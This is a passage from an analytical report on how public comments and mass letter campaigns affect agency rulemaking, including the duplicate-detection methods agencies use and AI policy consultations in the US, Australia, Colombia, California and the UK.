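The uptake labels also came from language models. People who checked a sample without seeing the labels agreed with 80 percent of the "direct uptake" labels, or 86 percent if close paraphrases counted. The agencies' own responses give the labels some further support. Where an agency said it agreed with a comment, the comment's wording was in the rule 74 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent where the agency said it disagreed.

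Spangher and colleagues conclude that comments substantially affect regulations. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but it can't rule out that agencies would have made many of the same changes anyway, or that the company had already suggested its wording to officials in a meeting.

The two studies are compatible, although Love's finding sounds much more pessimistic. Love started with comments that agencies had cited and checked whether the text changed, while Spangher and colleagues started with changed text and checked whether a comment had supplied it. Their most comparable results roughly agree. In *DOCKET*, agencies accepted 25 percent of the comments they responded to and partly accepted another 11 percent, while about a third of the citations Love studied came with a change. Shapiro's figure for his 12 costly rules was slightly higher, at 42 percent of the issues commenters raised.

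### How much would have changed anyway?

Agencies rewrite proposals for many reasons besides public comments, including court rulings, White House review and changes of mind among their own staff. Knowing how much rules change in general helps in judging the effect of comments, but researchers disagree about how much they do.

Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared proposed and final rules sentence by sentence. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, did something similar for the EPA. Together with *DOCKET*, they give three estimates of how many proposed provisions survive:

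| Study | Rules compared | A provision survives if | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahey | 954 pairs of proposed and final rules | Its sentence structure is still recognisable | 32% |
| *DOCKET* | 6,954 dockets | The matching software finds a counterpart in the final rule | 57% |
| Fan and Yao | 29 EPA rulemakings | A final provision has at least a loosely similar meaning | 98% |

Leahey found that agencies removed more than six times as many provisions as they modified, and suggests that rulemaking works more like a filter than line-by-line editing. But Leahey acknowledges that the removals include provisions the agency rewrote beyond recognition, many of which Fan and Yao would class as modified. The studies also cover different rules, but most of the gap between 32 and 98 percent probably comes from the definitions. It is too early to say that agencies mostly respond to criticism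 by deleting provisions.

Fan and Yao then asked whether the EPA changed the provisions that people had commented on. They used language models to match 70,075 comments to 12,243 proposed provisions. Only 684 of the provisions, or 5.6 percent, had drawn a comment, but the EPA revised about half of all 12,243. Even if it had revised all 684, about 89 percent of its revisions would have been to provisions that nobody in the data had commented on.

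The true share is probably lower. More than half of the comments in the EPA's files consist only of an attachment, and many organisations send their most detailed work this way. Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments from the dockets they studied, so they will have missed many technical comments about particular provisions. They also do not know how many matches their software missed.

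The EPA revised 69 percent of the provisions that drew at least five commenters, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest. But this difference could arise even if comments had no effect. For example, the EPA might completely rewrite a controversial rule that attracts thousands of comments and hardly change a routine rule that attracts few. Across the two rules combined, provisions with more comments would change more often, even if comments made no difference within either rule.

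When Fan and Yao compared provisions within the same rule, the odds of revision were about 1.5 times as high for the heavily discussed ones. The margin of error ran from slightly lower odds to nearly three times as high, so it's unclear from the data whether comments had an effect.

They also found that the EPA revised provisions that someone had supported (68 percent) about as often as those that someone had opposed (62 percent). This is weak evidence that the agency does not treat comments as votes, because a revision could go in either direction and many provisions had both supporters and opponents.

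Fan and Yao's most useful result may be that software can mistake a change of substance for a light edit when it judges by how similar the old and new wording are. They checked 116 of the heavily discussed provisions themselves, asking whether a company would have to behave differently under the new text. The software had labelled 58 of these as light edits, but only 15 still counted as light edits after the check. If the Department of Labor changed "test the software every year" to "test the software every five years", the sentence would be almost the same but the rule would be far weaker. Any study that measures influence by counting shared words, as Dwidar and Thomas did, can miss a change like that.

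### What kind of comment works?

Former regulators say that evidence matters most. In 2024 Rachel Topazian, Emma McGinty and Shelley Hearne published a survey of 115 people who had worked on rules at the EPA. According to Tran and colleagues, the respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. The EPA likewise tells the public that a constructive comment with supporting information is more likely to inform its decision than one that only expresses support or disagreement.

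Rule writers have some incentive to say that they follow the evidence, and the survey covers one unusually technical agency. But its findings are at least consistent with what agencies do. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments that members of Congress sent to the SEC from 2010 to 2022. The SEC responded more to comments of higher quality. It did not cite committee chairs or members of the majority party more often, even though they can make life difficult for an agency. Kinnard measured citations, which show whose comments the SEC chose to discuss but may not show whose advice it took.

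The type of request also seems to matter. In Shapiro's 12 rules, agencies agreed with 54 percent of requests to clarify the text, 38 percent of requests to change its substance, and 29 percent of economic comments. Whether one commenter or several raised an issue made no difference to the rate of agreement, but agencies wrote longer replies when several did.

So the payroll company would probably do better to ask the Department of Labor what counts as "customised" software than to argue that the whole rule costs too much. That is partly because the Department gives up nothing by clarifying a term. A high success rate can mean that a commenter asked for very little. A trade association that wins one large exemption after ten refusals may have far more influence than one that wins ten clarifications.

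Commenters may also face less competition than the size of a docket suggests. In *DOCKET*, among provisions that received any comments, the median received two. Even on a controversial rule, a software engineer who explains why one testing requirement won't work could be the only person to raise the point.

Occasionally an agency reports that it made a change commenters wanted. In 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, was deciding how to cover a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, and its proposal excluded people with Down syndrome. More than 1,000 relatives and carers of people with Down syndrome submitted comments, over a tenth of the total. *A review of public comments* reports that Medicare removed the exclusion and noted the change in its decision, and concludes that the campaign influenced the agency. Medicare had an interest in looking responsive,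 so its own account is not proof, but it did make the one specific change the families had asked for.

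## What do agencies do with thousands of copies of the same letter?

In 2014 the EPA proposed a rule defining which streams and wetlands the Clean Water Act protects, and received more than a million comments. About 90 percent were copies of letters that interest groups had written for their supporters, according to Rachel Augustine Potter's 2017 Brookings report, *More than spam?* Agencies handle dockets like this with de-duplication software, which groups identical or similar comments so that staff can read each group once.

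ACUS advises agencies to use these tools. It said in an earlier recommendation, quoted on the software vendor Texifter's blog, that the APA requires agencies to consider every comment but does not require a person to read every identical copy. The EPA posts one record for each campaign on Regulations.gov. The record includes a sample letter, the number of copies and the sponsor's name, if the EPA knows it, according to *Fake It Till They Make It*, Balla's 2020 testimony to a House subcommittee.

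### How the software finds copies

Commercial programs differ, but a common method splits each comment into short, overlapping word sequences. With sequences of three words, "test hiring software every year" becomes "test hiring software", "hiring software every" and "software every year". To compare two comments, the program counts the distinct sequences that appear in both and divides by the number that appear in either. The result, called the Jaccard similarity, runs from 0 percent for comments with no sequence in common to 100 percent for exact copies. The program then groups comments whose similarity is above a threshold the agency has chosen.

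Suppose a union writes a 202-word letter supporting the Department of Labor's hiring rule. If no phrase repeats, the letter contains 200 three-word sequences. The program compares it with four other letters:

| The other letter | Sequences in both | Sequences in either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| A copy with one word changed in the middle | 197 | 203 | 97% |
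| A copy with a 50-word personal paragraph at the top | 200 | 250 | 80% |
| A different letter of the same length | 2 | 398 | 0.5% |

Now suppose 30,000 members send the letter. Of these, 26,000 change nothing, 3,000 change one word and 1,000 add a paragraph of their own. With a threshold of 90 percent, the 29,000 letters without an added paragraph form one group, so staff read one of those and the other 1,000. If the Department lowers the threshold to 75 percent and compares every letter with the union's original, all 30,000 go into one group and staff read a single letter. They save a lot of time, but they miss the paragraph from an applicant whom the same software has rejected two hundred times. It is safer to have the program remove the union's text and show staff what is left.

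Reeve Bull, then research director of ACUS, said in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 151* that the software can show staff whether letters are, for example, 100 percent or 95 percent identical. High thresholds work less well on very short letters. Changing one word in the middle of a 12-word letter alters three of its ten sequences and cuts the overlap to 54 percent. The method fails when the whole letter is reworded, which language models have made easy to do.

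### Finding copies without comparing every pair

Thirty thousand letters make about 450 million possible pairs, and a million letters make about 500 billion. A technique called MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s to find duplicate web pages, makes each comparison much cheaper:

1. The program uses a formula, called a hash function, to turn every word sequence into a number. The numbers look random, but the same sequence always gets the same number.
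2. It keeps only the smallest number from each letter.
3. It repeats this with, say, 200 different formulas, so that a list of 200 numbers stands for each letter.
4. It estimates the overlap between two letters from the share of positions where their lists agree. If 160 of the 200 numbers match, the estimate is 80 percent.

This works because each sequence is equally likely to get the smallest number. The union's letter and the copy with the added paragraph together contain 250 different sequences, 200 that appear in both and 50 that appear only in the copy. If one of the 200 shared sequences gets the smallest number, both letters keep that number. Otherwise, they keep different numbers. The chance of a match is therefore 200 in 250, which is the overlap. With 200 formulas, the estimate will typically be off by about three percentage points.

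The program still has to avoid comparing most pairs. It can cut each list into 20 blocks of ten numbers, put letters in the same bin if they match on all ten numbers in a block, and compare only letters that share a bin. This second step is called locality-sensitive hashing. The copy with one changed word is almost certain to share a bin with the original, and the copy with the added paragraph has about a 90 percent chance. The unrelated letter has almost no chance, so the program rarely compares it with the original.

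### Who organises the campaigns?

Mass comment campaigns are one of the few forms of lobbying in which business is not the main participant. Potter examined 359 rules that the EPA proposed from 2007 to 2014 and found that 57, or 16 percent, drew at least one campaign. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry, and their campaigns were about twice as large. In a later set of more than 1,000 EPA campaigns, Balla attributed 75 percent to environmental groups, unions and progressive organisations, and 25 percent to regulated industries such as farming and energy.

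Most campaigns are much smaller than the famous ones. *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* (Prasad, 2019) reported that the EPA received an average of 10,487 letters per campaign, but the median was 408. The average letter was 223 words long.

*Public Pressure Campaigns and Bureaucratic Policymaking* (Judge-Lord, 2021), a doctoral dissertation, examines who was behind the letters at other agencies, using 58 million comments sent to 161 agencies between 2005 and 2020. Judge-Lord used a version of the word-sequence method, removing any ten-word phrase that came from the proposed rule and then looking for comments that shared a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others. In the chapter *Public Pressure*, Judge-Lord reports that 100 advocacy organisations mobilised over 80 percent of all comments. "Astroturf" campaigns, which create a false appearance of public support, were rare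 and nearly always responded to a large campaign on the other side.

These organisations have reasons to run a campaign even if they don't expect to change the rule. A campaign shows members that the group is working for them, which encourages donations, and it collects contact details for the next campaign. It can also give officials political cover. In 2011 an EPA official told a House committee that there was "tremendous public support" for a clean air rule and cited more than 800,000 comments. According to Potter, about two-thirds of those comments came from campaigns.

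Businesses have less need to build a list of supporters, so Judge-Lord expects them to organise the public only when they think it will help them win. That difference affects any comparison of how often the two kinds of campaign succeed.

### Do campaigns change rules?

*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The EPA mentioned campaigns when it answered comments, but it cited them at lower rates than other comments. Its final rules mostly did not make the changes that commenters asked for, especially those that campaigns requested.

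Prasad, who worked on the study, had published figures from an earlier version, which covered 21 rules, 720 campaigns and 417 comments from companies and other organisations:

| | Campaigns | Other group comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of times the EPA cited each | 3 | 14 |
| Requested changes that matched actual changes | 26% | 42% |

In the published article, campaigns also had less success, but the article covers more campaigns, so the 26 and 42 percent figures are best treated as provisional. Its finding about lower citation rates seems to conflict with the first row of the table. The most likely explanation is that the EPA acknowledged both kinds of comment about equally often but returned to the longer ones much more often. Balla testified that the EPA often mentions a campaign once and gives all its letters one brief answer, while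 it responds separately to each argument in a detailed comment.

The researchers compared what campaigns requested with what the EPA did on five features of each rule: whom it covered, which substances it covered, the outcomes it required, its deadlines, and its monitoring and reporting requirements. If a campaign asked for stricter limits and an earlier deadline, and the EPA changed only the limits, that counted as a match on the limits but not on the deadline.

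Campaigns may have matched less often because of what they asked for. Most campaigns from supporters of regulation asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies wanted lighter requirements or more time. The EPA may find it easier to extend a deadline than to tighten a limit, whoever asks. Potter also found that 57 percent of campaigns asked the EPA to finalise the rule as proposed, so a study of requested changes could miss any success those campaigns had.

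In the chapter *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord makes a more basic objection to how Balla and colleagues compared the success of form letters with that of long technical comments. The Sierra Club uses the two together. Its lawyers write the technical comment, and its digital team sends out a form letter in support. Judge-Lord thinks researchers should ask whether the lawyers' comment does better when a campaign backs it.

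On the EPA's water rule, the Natural Resources Defense Council sent a 69-page comment on behalf of several organisations, and a coalition of 15 environmental groups organised about 944,000 letters. The final rule gave the coalition some of what it wanted. But by Judge-Lord's scoring, a coalition led by Earthjustice did equally well on a rule about fine air particles, for which it organised no letters.

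To study more rules, Judge-Lord chose 31 that had drawn a mass comment campaign and 45 that had drawn comments from the same organisations but no campaign. Students scored how far each final rule had moved towards what a commenter wanted, from −2 (the opposite of the request) to 2 (most of the request). Judge-Lord then grouped the commenters into 256 coalitions, 102 of which were organisations acting alone.

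Campaigns did not clearly help. In the main model, public-interest coalitions that ran campaigns scored about one point lower than those that didn't. Private-interest coalitions that ran campaigns scored about half a point higher than those that didn't, but there were only 11 of these campaigning coalitions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Judge-Lord also found no reliable link between a coalition being led by businesses and its success, although the Yackees had found one in their study of less contentious rules.

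### Why a weak result is hard to read

Advocacy groups often organise letters against rules they are likely to lose on, so these scores don't show that campaigns backfire. When Judge-Lord compared the same organisations across different rules, public-interest campaigns were again associated with less success, but mainly under President Trump, when most of these groups opposed the agencies' plans. Coalitions that supported a proposal scored about 1.5 points higher than those that opposed it. As with the retail investors who wrote to the SEC, a group's success depends heavily on whether the agency already agrees with it.

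Judge-Lord's sample also includes only proposals that led to a final rule, so it leaves out any that an agency withdrew because of a letter campaign, which might be the biggest success a campaign can have. An agency that expects a campaign may also write a more cautious proposal. And with only 46 coalitions running campaigns, the study could miss a small effect.

Campaigns might also affect rules by influencing Congress. In the early 2000s the Federal Trade Commission proposed the Do Not Call rule to limit telemarketing, and thousands of people wrote in support. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" members of Congress whom the industry was counting on to stop the rule. Congress then passed a law confirming the agency's authority.

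Judge-Lord's statistics do not establish that this happens often. In the main results, each additional supportive member of Congress was associated with a difference of only 0.008 points on the five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. Yet in the dissertation's conclusion, Judge-Lord calls the number of allies in Congress the only clear predictor of success that a coalition can control. Rules with more mass comments did attract more comments from legislators, but a controversial rule would probably attract both anyway.

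Public participation could matter later, if someone challenges the rule in court. *How Public Participation Shapes Policy Outcomes in the Supreme Court* (Frawley-Panyard, 2026) describes Judge-Lord's newer study of Supreme Court cases from 1980 to 2024. Preliminary results suggest that rules may survive more often when a wide range of people and groups took part. But agencies may also prepare such rules more carefully, which could explain the pattern, and thousands of copies of one letter do not amount to a wide range of views.

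### What should the numbers count for?

Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments* that agencies should take people's views seriously even when they come without data. The APA lets people submit "views" as well as data and arguments, and Congress often asks agencies to decide more than technical questions. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, has to weigh scenic and historical values against mining and timber. Mendelson wants agencies to consider people's views and answer them, at least briefly, but not to treat comments as votes. She also sees no reason to dismiss a letter because a group supplied the wording, since companies pay professionals to write their comments.

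*Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs* (Herz, 2021) raises the sceptics' question of what the copies add if agencies read comments instead of counting them. Dmitry Epstein, Josiah Heidt and Cynthia Farina argued in 2014 that because the law requires agencies to decide by reasoned analysis of the facts, even hundreds of thousands of letters expressing a preference have little value. The people who write are also self-selected, and most hear about a rule from one of a few organisations.

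The strength of each argument depends on what the agency has to decide. Mendelson gives the example of a 2010 disability rule that raised the question of how much a nearby accessible toilet matters to wheelchair users. An engineer can estimate the cost of building one, but not its effect on someone's dignity. Comments from wheelchair users are directly relevant, and Mendelson argues that an agency should consider who is writing. De-duplication can hide the fact that a commenter uses a wheelchair if they mention it only in a line added to a form letter.

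Even on a question of values, officials can choose the total that suits them. When President Trump ordered the repeal of the EPA's water rule, he pointed to strong opposition from farmers and ranchers. Campaigns against the rule had gathered about 27,000 letters, compared with 944,000 in support. Fake comments, like some of the 22 million the Federal Communications Commission received on internet rules, make totals even less trustworthy.

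The sceptics have a much stronger case on technical facts. When the Department of Transportation considered letting drivers switch off their airbags in the 1990s, many people wrote in with largely unfounded fears about them. The number of letters had no bearing on how dangerous airbags were, but it did alert the Department to a widespread misunderstanding. After holding focus groups, the Department decided that a public information campaign would do more for safety than letting everyone switch off their airbags.

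Some of the same commenters also said that drivers should be free to decide for themselves, which is a question of values that crash tests cannot answer. The Department of Labor would face a similar mix of factual questions and questions of values with its hiring rule. Although thirty thousand letters cannot show that a test of hiring software works for an employer with forty applicants, they can give the Department a reason to explain whether software should be allowed to reject someone before a person has looked at the application.

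## Who answers when governments ask about AI, and what changes as a result?

When US agencies ask about AI, most of the replies are short letters from individuals. Tran and colleagues started with the 13,698 comments in their 40 federal dockets and kept only those they thought substantial enough to study. They dropped 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about three-quarters of the total. Individuals wrote 80 percent of these, and nearly all the others were form letters. The researchers then removed near-copies, extra attachments and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

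Most of the original letters probably came from a single docket, the White House's 2025 request for information for its AI Action Plan, a national strategy. The request drew more than 10,000 comments. As an example of near-copies, Tran and colleagues reproduce two letters in which most of the sentences are identical, one from an artist and one from the owner of a small animation business. Both letters complain that technology companies took the writer's work without consent or payment and now want special exemptions from copyright law.

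The cut is reasonable for a study of cited evidence, because a one-paragraph letter rarely cites anything. But it also excludes comments such as four sentences from an illustrator about losing work to image generators, so the results describe organisations much better than they describe the public. Individuals sent most of the original comments, but businesses were the largest group among those that remained, with 709.

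### Who supplies the evidence?

Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the citations from each comment, and sorted about 26,500 of them into research articles, legal sources, government documents and other websites. More than half were to websites. The researchers then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of the same length. In the next table, a business comment counts as 1:

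| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, so a university comment of that length would have nine or ten. Some figures for the smaller groups are imprecise. The legal figures for universities and government bodies, and the research figure for trade associations, may differ from 1 only by chance.

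In these results, companies cite less research and law than universities and charities do. This counts against information capture through comments, because companies should cite more if they were supplying more technical evidence than anyone else could match.

However, the comparison holds length constant, and writing at great length is one way to overwhelm an agency. In the researchers' model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a company that wrote 20 pages would cite about as many sources as a charity that wrote ten.

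Citations are also an incomplete measure of technical information. A software vendor may send the Department of Labor results from its own hiring tests, which nobody else in the docket has, and cite nothing. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies leave much of the legal and regulatory work to their trade associations, which would explain why associations cite legal sources at over three times the rate of individual firms. An agency may receive an informal letter from a company and a heavily footnoted one from the association that represents it.

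The researchers had expected companies to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. More than half of the 779 commenters they examined cited something their own organisation had produced. Thirty-eight of them accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. If repeated self-citation lets a few organisations shape the evidence, those organisations are not only from industry.

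Companies did stand out for citing preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Preprints made up 64 percent of companies' citations to their own research, compared with 39 percent for universities. The company figure comes from only 117 citations, and preprints are normal in AI research, so this doesn't show that the companies' evidence was worse.

Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone do not appear to be a means of information capture. AI companies can also reach officials through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress, and the researchers think industry has an enormous advantage in those channels.

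The study also can't show who persuaded the agencies. It records the evidence commenters supplied, but not whether an official read or acted on it. A university might cite forty papers and change nothing, while a company that cites two gets the exemption it wanted. The SEC's treatment of experts' letters gives some reason to expect such outcomes.

### What did three governments do with the answers?

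Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. They chose these countries partly because all three published the comments they received. The table uses the shares from their tables, and the Australian shares cover the 447 responses that the government published:

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
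| Subject | AI models that anyone can download | Responsible AI | A national plan for ethical AI |
| Time to reply | Five weeks | Nine weeks | Just over a week |
| Written responses | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Individuals | 74% | 36% | 1% |
| Firms and trade associations | 12% | 30% | 25% |
| Universities and research bodies | 8% | 15% | 58% |
| Non-profits | 5% | 14% | 4% |
| Government's response | About four months later | Over five months later | Six days later |

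The Colombian figures are not directly comparable with the others. Colombia's form asked people where they worked, so a professor who answered as a private citizen would probably be counted under universities. Still, the consultation clearly reached very few people outside the professions that already dealt with AI.

Colombia's science ministry gave people little chance to take part. It released the draft plan two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement. One respondent reported trouble finding the plan. The ministry's social media post went out on 1 February 2024, five days before the deadline.

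The final plan, published on 12 February, said that citizens' comments had improved it. The ministry later told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the responses and added relevant contributions. Staff could have read the 73 forms in six days, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not point out any changes, so outsiders could not easily check the ministry's account.

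In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comment on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Its notice had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and many people answered only a few. Officials promoted the consultation mainly in speeches at Washington think tanks. A third of the individuals who replied were anonymous, and they strongly supported open models.

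The NTIA's July 2024 report advised the government not to restrict open models for the time being. That was close to what many of these people wanted, but it doesn't show that they influenced the agency. Aaronson and Moreno found that the report did not explain how the comments had shaped its conclusions.

Australia made the most effort. Its industry department held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller roundtables, then published an interim response linking its plans to the comments. The response addressed points from Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. After commenters asked for specialist oversight, the government also set up a temporary expert group to advise on AI safeguards. Some of the interest in the consultation may have come from a royal commission report on Robodebt, which was released while the consultation was open. Under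 Robodebt, the government had used an automated system to pursue welfare recipients for money, often unlawfully.

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems fair for Colombia but harsh for Australia, which answered individual submissions and took at least one step that commenters had requested. They also criticise all three for hearing from less than one percent of the population. Hardly any written consultation could reach one percent, which in Australia would have meant more than a quarter of a million responses. The narrow range of people who replied in Colombia is a better reason for concern than the number.

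### California narrows a rule on automated decisions

The real rule closest to the imaginary Department of Labor hiring rule comes from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law. In November 2024 the agency proposed rules on automated decision-making technology, meaning software that businesses use to make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. It took comments, published a revised draft in May 2025 and took comments on that draft until 2 June.

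This consultation led to binding rules, unlike those that Aaronson and Moreno studied. The board approved the rules unanimously on 24 July 2025. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments* (2025), the rules took effect in January 2026, with some requirements phased in over several years.

The main dispute was over how much software the rules should cover. The first draft included software that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected to the draft in February, partly because it thought the rules conflicted with rights and exemptions already in the statute. The final definition is narrower and covers technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making (Lowenstein Sandler, *Automated Decision-Making Under the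 Microscope*, 2025).

Suppose an employer's software scores each applicant, and a manager relies heavily on the score but also reads the applications and makes the final choice. The first draft of the rule would probably have covered the software, but the final rule probably doesn't, because the manager makes the decision. The final rule does apply if the employer rejects everyone below a certain score without looking at their applications.

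Both sides were unhappy with the result. Consumer Reports (2025), a consumer group, welcomed a clarification that businesses must tell people the outcome of a significant decision, but called the "overall contraction in scope" disappointing. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wrote that it appreciated many of the May changes, in a letter published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025). In another volume of the agency's published comments, an association of firms that handle payroll and personnel for other employers also welcomed the changes but still had concerns. When the board approved the rules, CalChamber complained that the board had "seemingly ignored some 400 pages of public comments".

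The groups' different baselines help explain these reactions. Consumer Reports compared the revised draft with the broader one from November, while CalChamber compared the final rules with what it had asked for and thought the agency had conceded too little. A researcher might therefore say that business lost if they measured success by agreement with the final text, but would say that it won if they measured movement from the first draft.

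The draft changed in the direction business commenters wanted, but they were not the only ones asking. CalChamber's own statement mentions suggestions that Governor Gavin Newsom and about two dozen legislators made that spring. The agency published its narrower draft soon afterwards. It may have been responding to the comments, the politicians or both, and the politicians may have been repeating what businesses had told them. The agency may also have been over-proposing in its broad first draft.

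California law requires the agency to summarise every objection and recommendation about the proposal in a final statement of reasons, and to explain either how it changed the rule in response or why it did not. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* runs to 58 pages. The federal duty is less strict and covers only significant comments. But a California agency that narrowed a rule to satisfy the governor would still have good reason to cite the commenters' arguments as its explanation.

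### Advice on frontier AI

California also asked for comments on a report that had no legal force. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier AI models, and asked three experts to lead a report on how the state should govern AI. Their working group put a draft online in March 2025 with a feedback form. The group received more than 60 submissions (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them.

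One of the main disagreements was about training compute, the amount of calculation a developer uses to build a model. Governments often use it to decide which models a law covers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Everyone who raised the subject agreed that such thresholds had serious flaws, but some commenters thought they were useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly.

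The final report strengthened its criticism of relying on training compute alone. It also changed its advice on adverse event reporting, in which developers tell the government about harm that their systems have caused. Several commenters had complained that the draft did not define terms such as "incident" and "harm". The final version put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that numerous minor reports would not hide the serious ones. It also added material on whistleblowers who are not employees, and on how forcing companies to disclose information might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

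This is a much clearer account of what changed than the NTIA or Colombia gave, but it leaves two gaps. First, Bommasani and colleagues say they revised the report because of feedback, further review and rapid changes in AI, but they don't say which reason led to each revision. Two dozen named experts had also reviewed the draft, so some revisions may have come from them rather than from public feedback. Second, the summary doesn't name commenters because the feedback form promised privacy, so readers can't tell whether companies succeeded more often than charities did.

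In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law defines those models by training compute and adds a company revenue test for the strictest duties. The working group's report had advised against using compute alone, but had also warned against general measures of company size. A commenter who wanted California to abandon compute thresholds could therefore have improved the report and still not gotten the law they wanted.

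### Britain's plan for copyright

The artists' complaints that Tran and colleagues removed as near-copies were also the subject of a much larger argument in Britain. From December 2024 to February 2025 the UK government asked how copyright law should treat the use of books, music and other works to train AI models. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* describes four options. The shares who supported each come from a law firm's summary, Birketts' *Copyright and AI training*:

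| Option | Share of online responses |
|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Allow training on copyright works without restriction | 0.5% |
| Allow training unless the rights holder opts out | 3% |

The government had said it preferred the last option because it thought an opt-out would balance the interests of rights holders and AI developers.

The consultation drew 11,512 responses, but the percentages cover only the 10,112 submitted through the online survey, as MLex's *UK AI copyright consultation shows vast majority want licenses in all cases* (2025) reports. The online figures are also a poor guide to British public opinion. Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a "well-coordinated campaign" by well-known rights holders, who had much more reason to reply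 than the average person. The 88 percent mostly reflects how many people in or close to the creative industries the campaign could reach, and how little they supported the government's plan.

Squire Patton Boggs treats the response as evidence that the campaign was working. A year after the consultation opened, the government had not introduced the opt-out. But much of the pressure came through Parliament, which was debating the Data (Use and Access) Bill while the consultation was open. AI and copyright became one of the main subjects of debate, and the House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for rights holders. Hundreds of artists, including Elton John and Paul McCartney, publicly supported that effort.

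The Commons and the Lords eventually compromised. According to Wiggin's *AI and copyright*, the resulting Act required the government to publish two documents before 18 March 2026. One was an assessment of how each of the four options would affect the finances of copyright owners and AI developers, including individuals and small businesses. The other was a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. The Act also required an interim statement, which the government published in December 2025 with the results of the consultation.

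The creative industries had not won the licensing law that most respondents wanted, but they had gained a delay and a promise of more evidence. The promise came from an Act of Parliament. The consultation probably helped by giving sympathetic members a large number to quote. However, the same organisations were both encouraging people to respond and lobbying Parliament, so it is very hard to say what would have happened without the responses.

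### The FTC's policy on accurate AI

The last case began in December 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to issue a policy statement on how its ban on deceptive practices applies to AI. The statement was due within 90 days and had to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to alter an AI model's truthful outputs.

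TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, wrote to the FTC in March, a day before the deadline, to argue that it should take comments even though the law did not require it to. The FTC had only two commissioners, both from the president's party, so neither was likely to dissent. TechFreedom also pointed out that the agency had brought just 13 consumer protection cases about AI. None seemed to have led to a ruling on the merits, which left little settled law for a policy statement to summarise.

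The FTC published a proposal on 1 July and took comments until the end of the month. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarises its main argument. AI companies tell customers that their products will give the best answer they can, so a company may be deceiving users if it steers a model away from the correct answer for some other purpose without telling them. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that this applies even if the company is trying to comply with a state law, such as Colorado's AI Act.

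For example, a vendor might adjust its hiring software because the software rejected women more often than equally qualified men. Under the FTC's theory, the adjustment could deceive employers who expected the most accurate prediction, unless the vendor told them about it clearly enough. A critic would answer that the original predictions may have been less accurate than the adjusted ones, because the software had learned from biased hiring decisions.

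Many well-known organisations asked the FTC to drop the proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) did so with eight other groups, and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw it "in its entirety". The National Consumer Law Center rejects the idea that removing bias from a system deceives its users in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*.

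Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) made the most detailed technical objection, arguing that a language model has no neutral state for a developer to restore. A model that has only learned to predict text is not much use, so developers train it further to answer questions and behave in particular ways. Every public version therefore reflects somebody's choices about what counts as a good answer. The three groups also argued that a government agency would violate the First Amendment if it decided which of those choices were acceptable.

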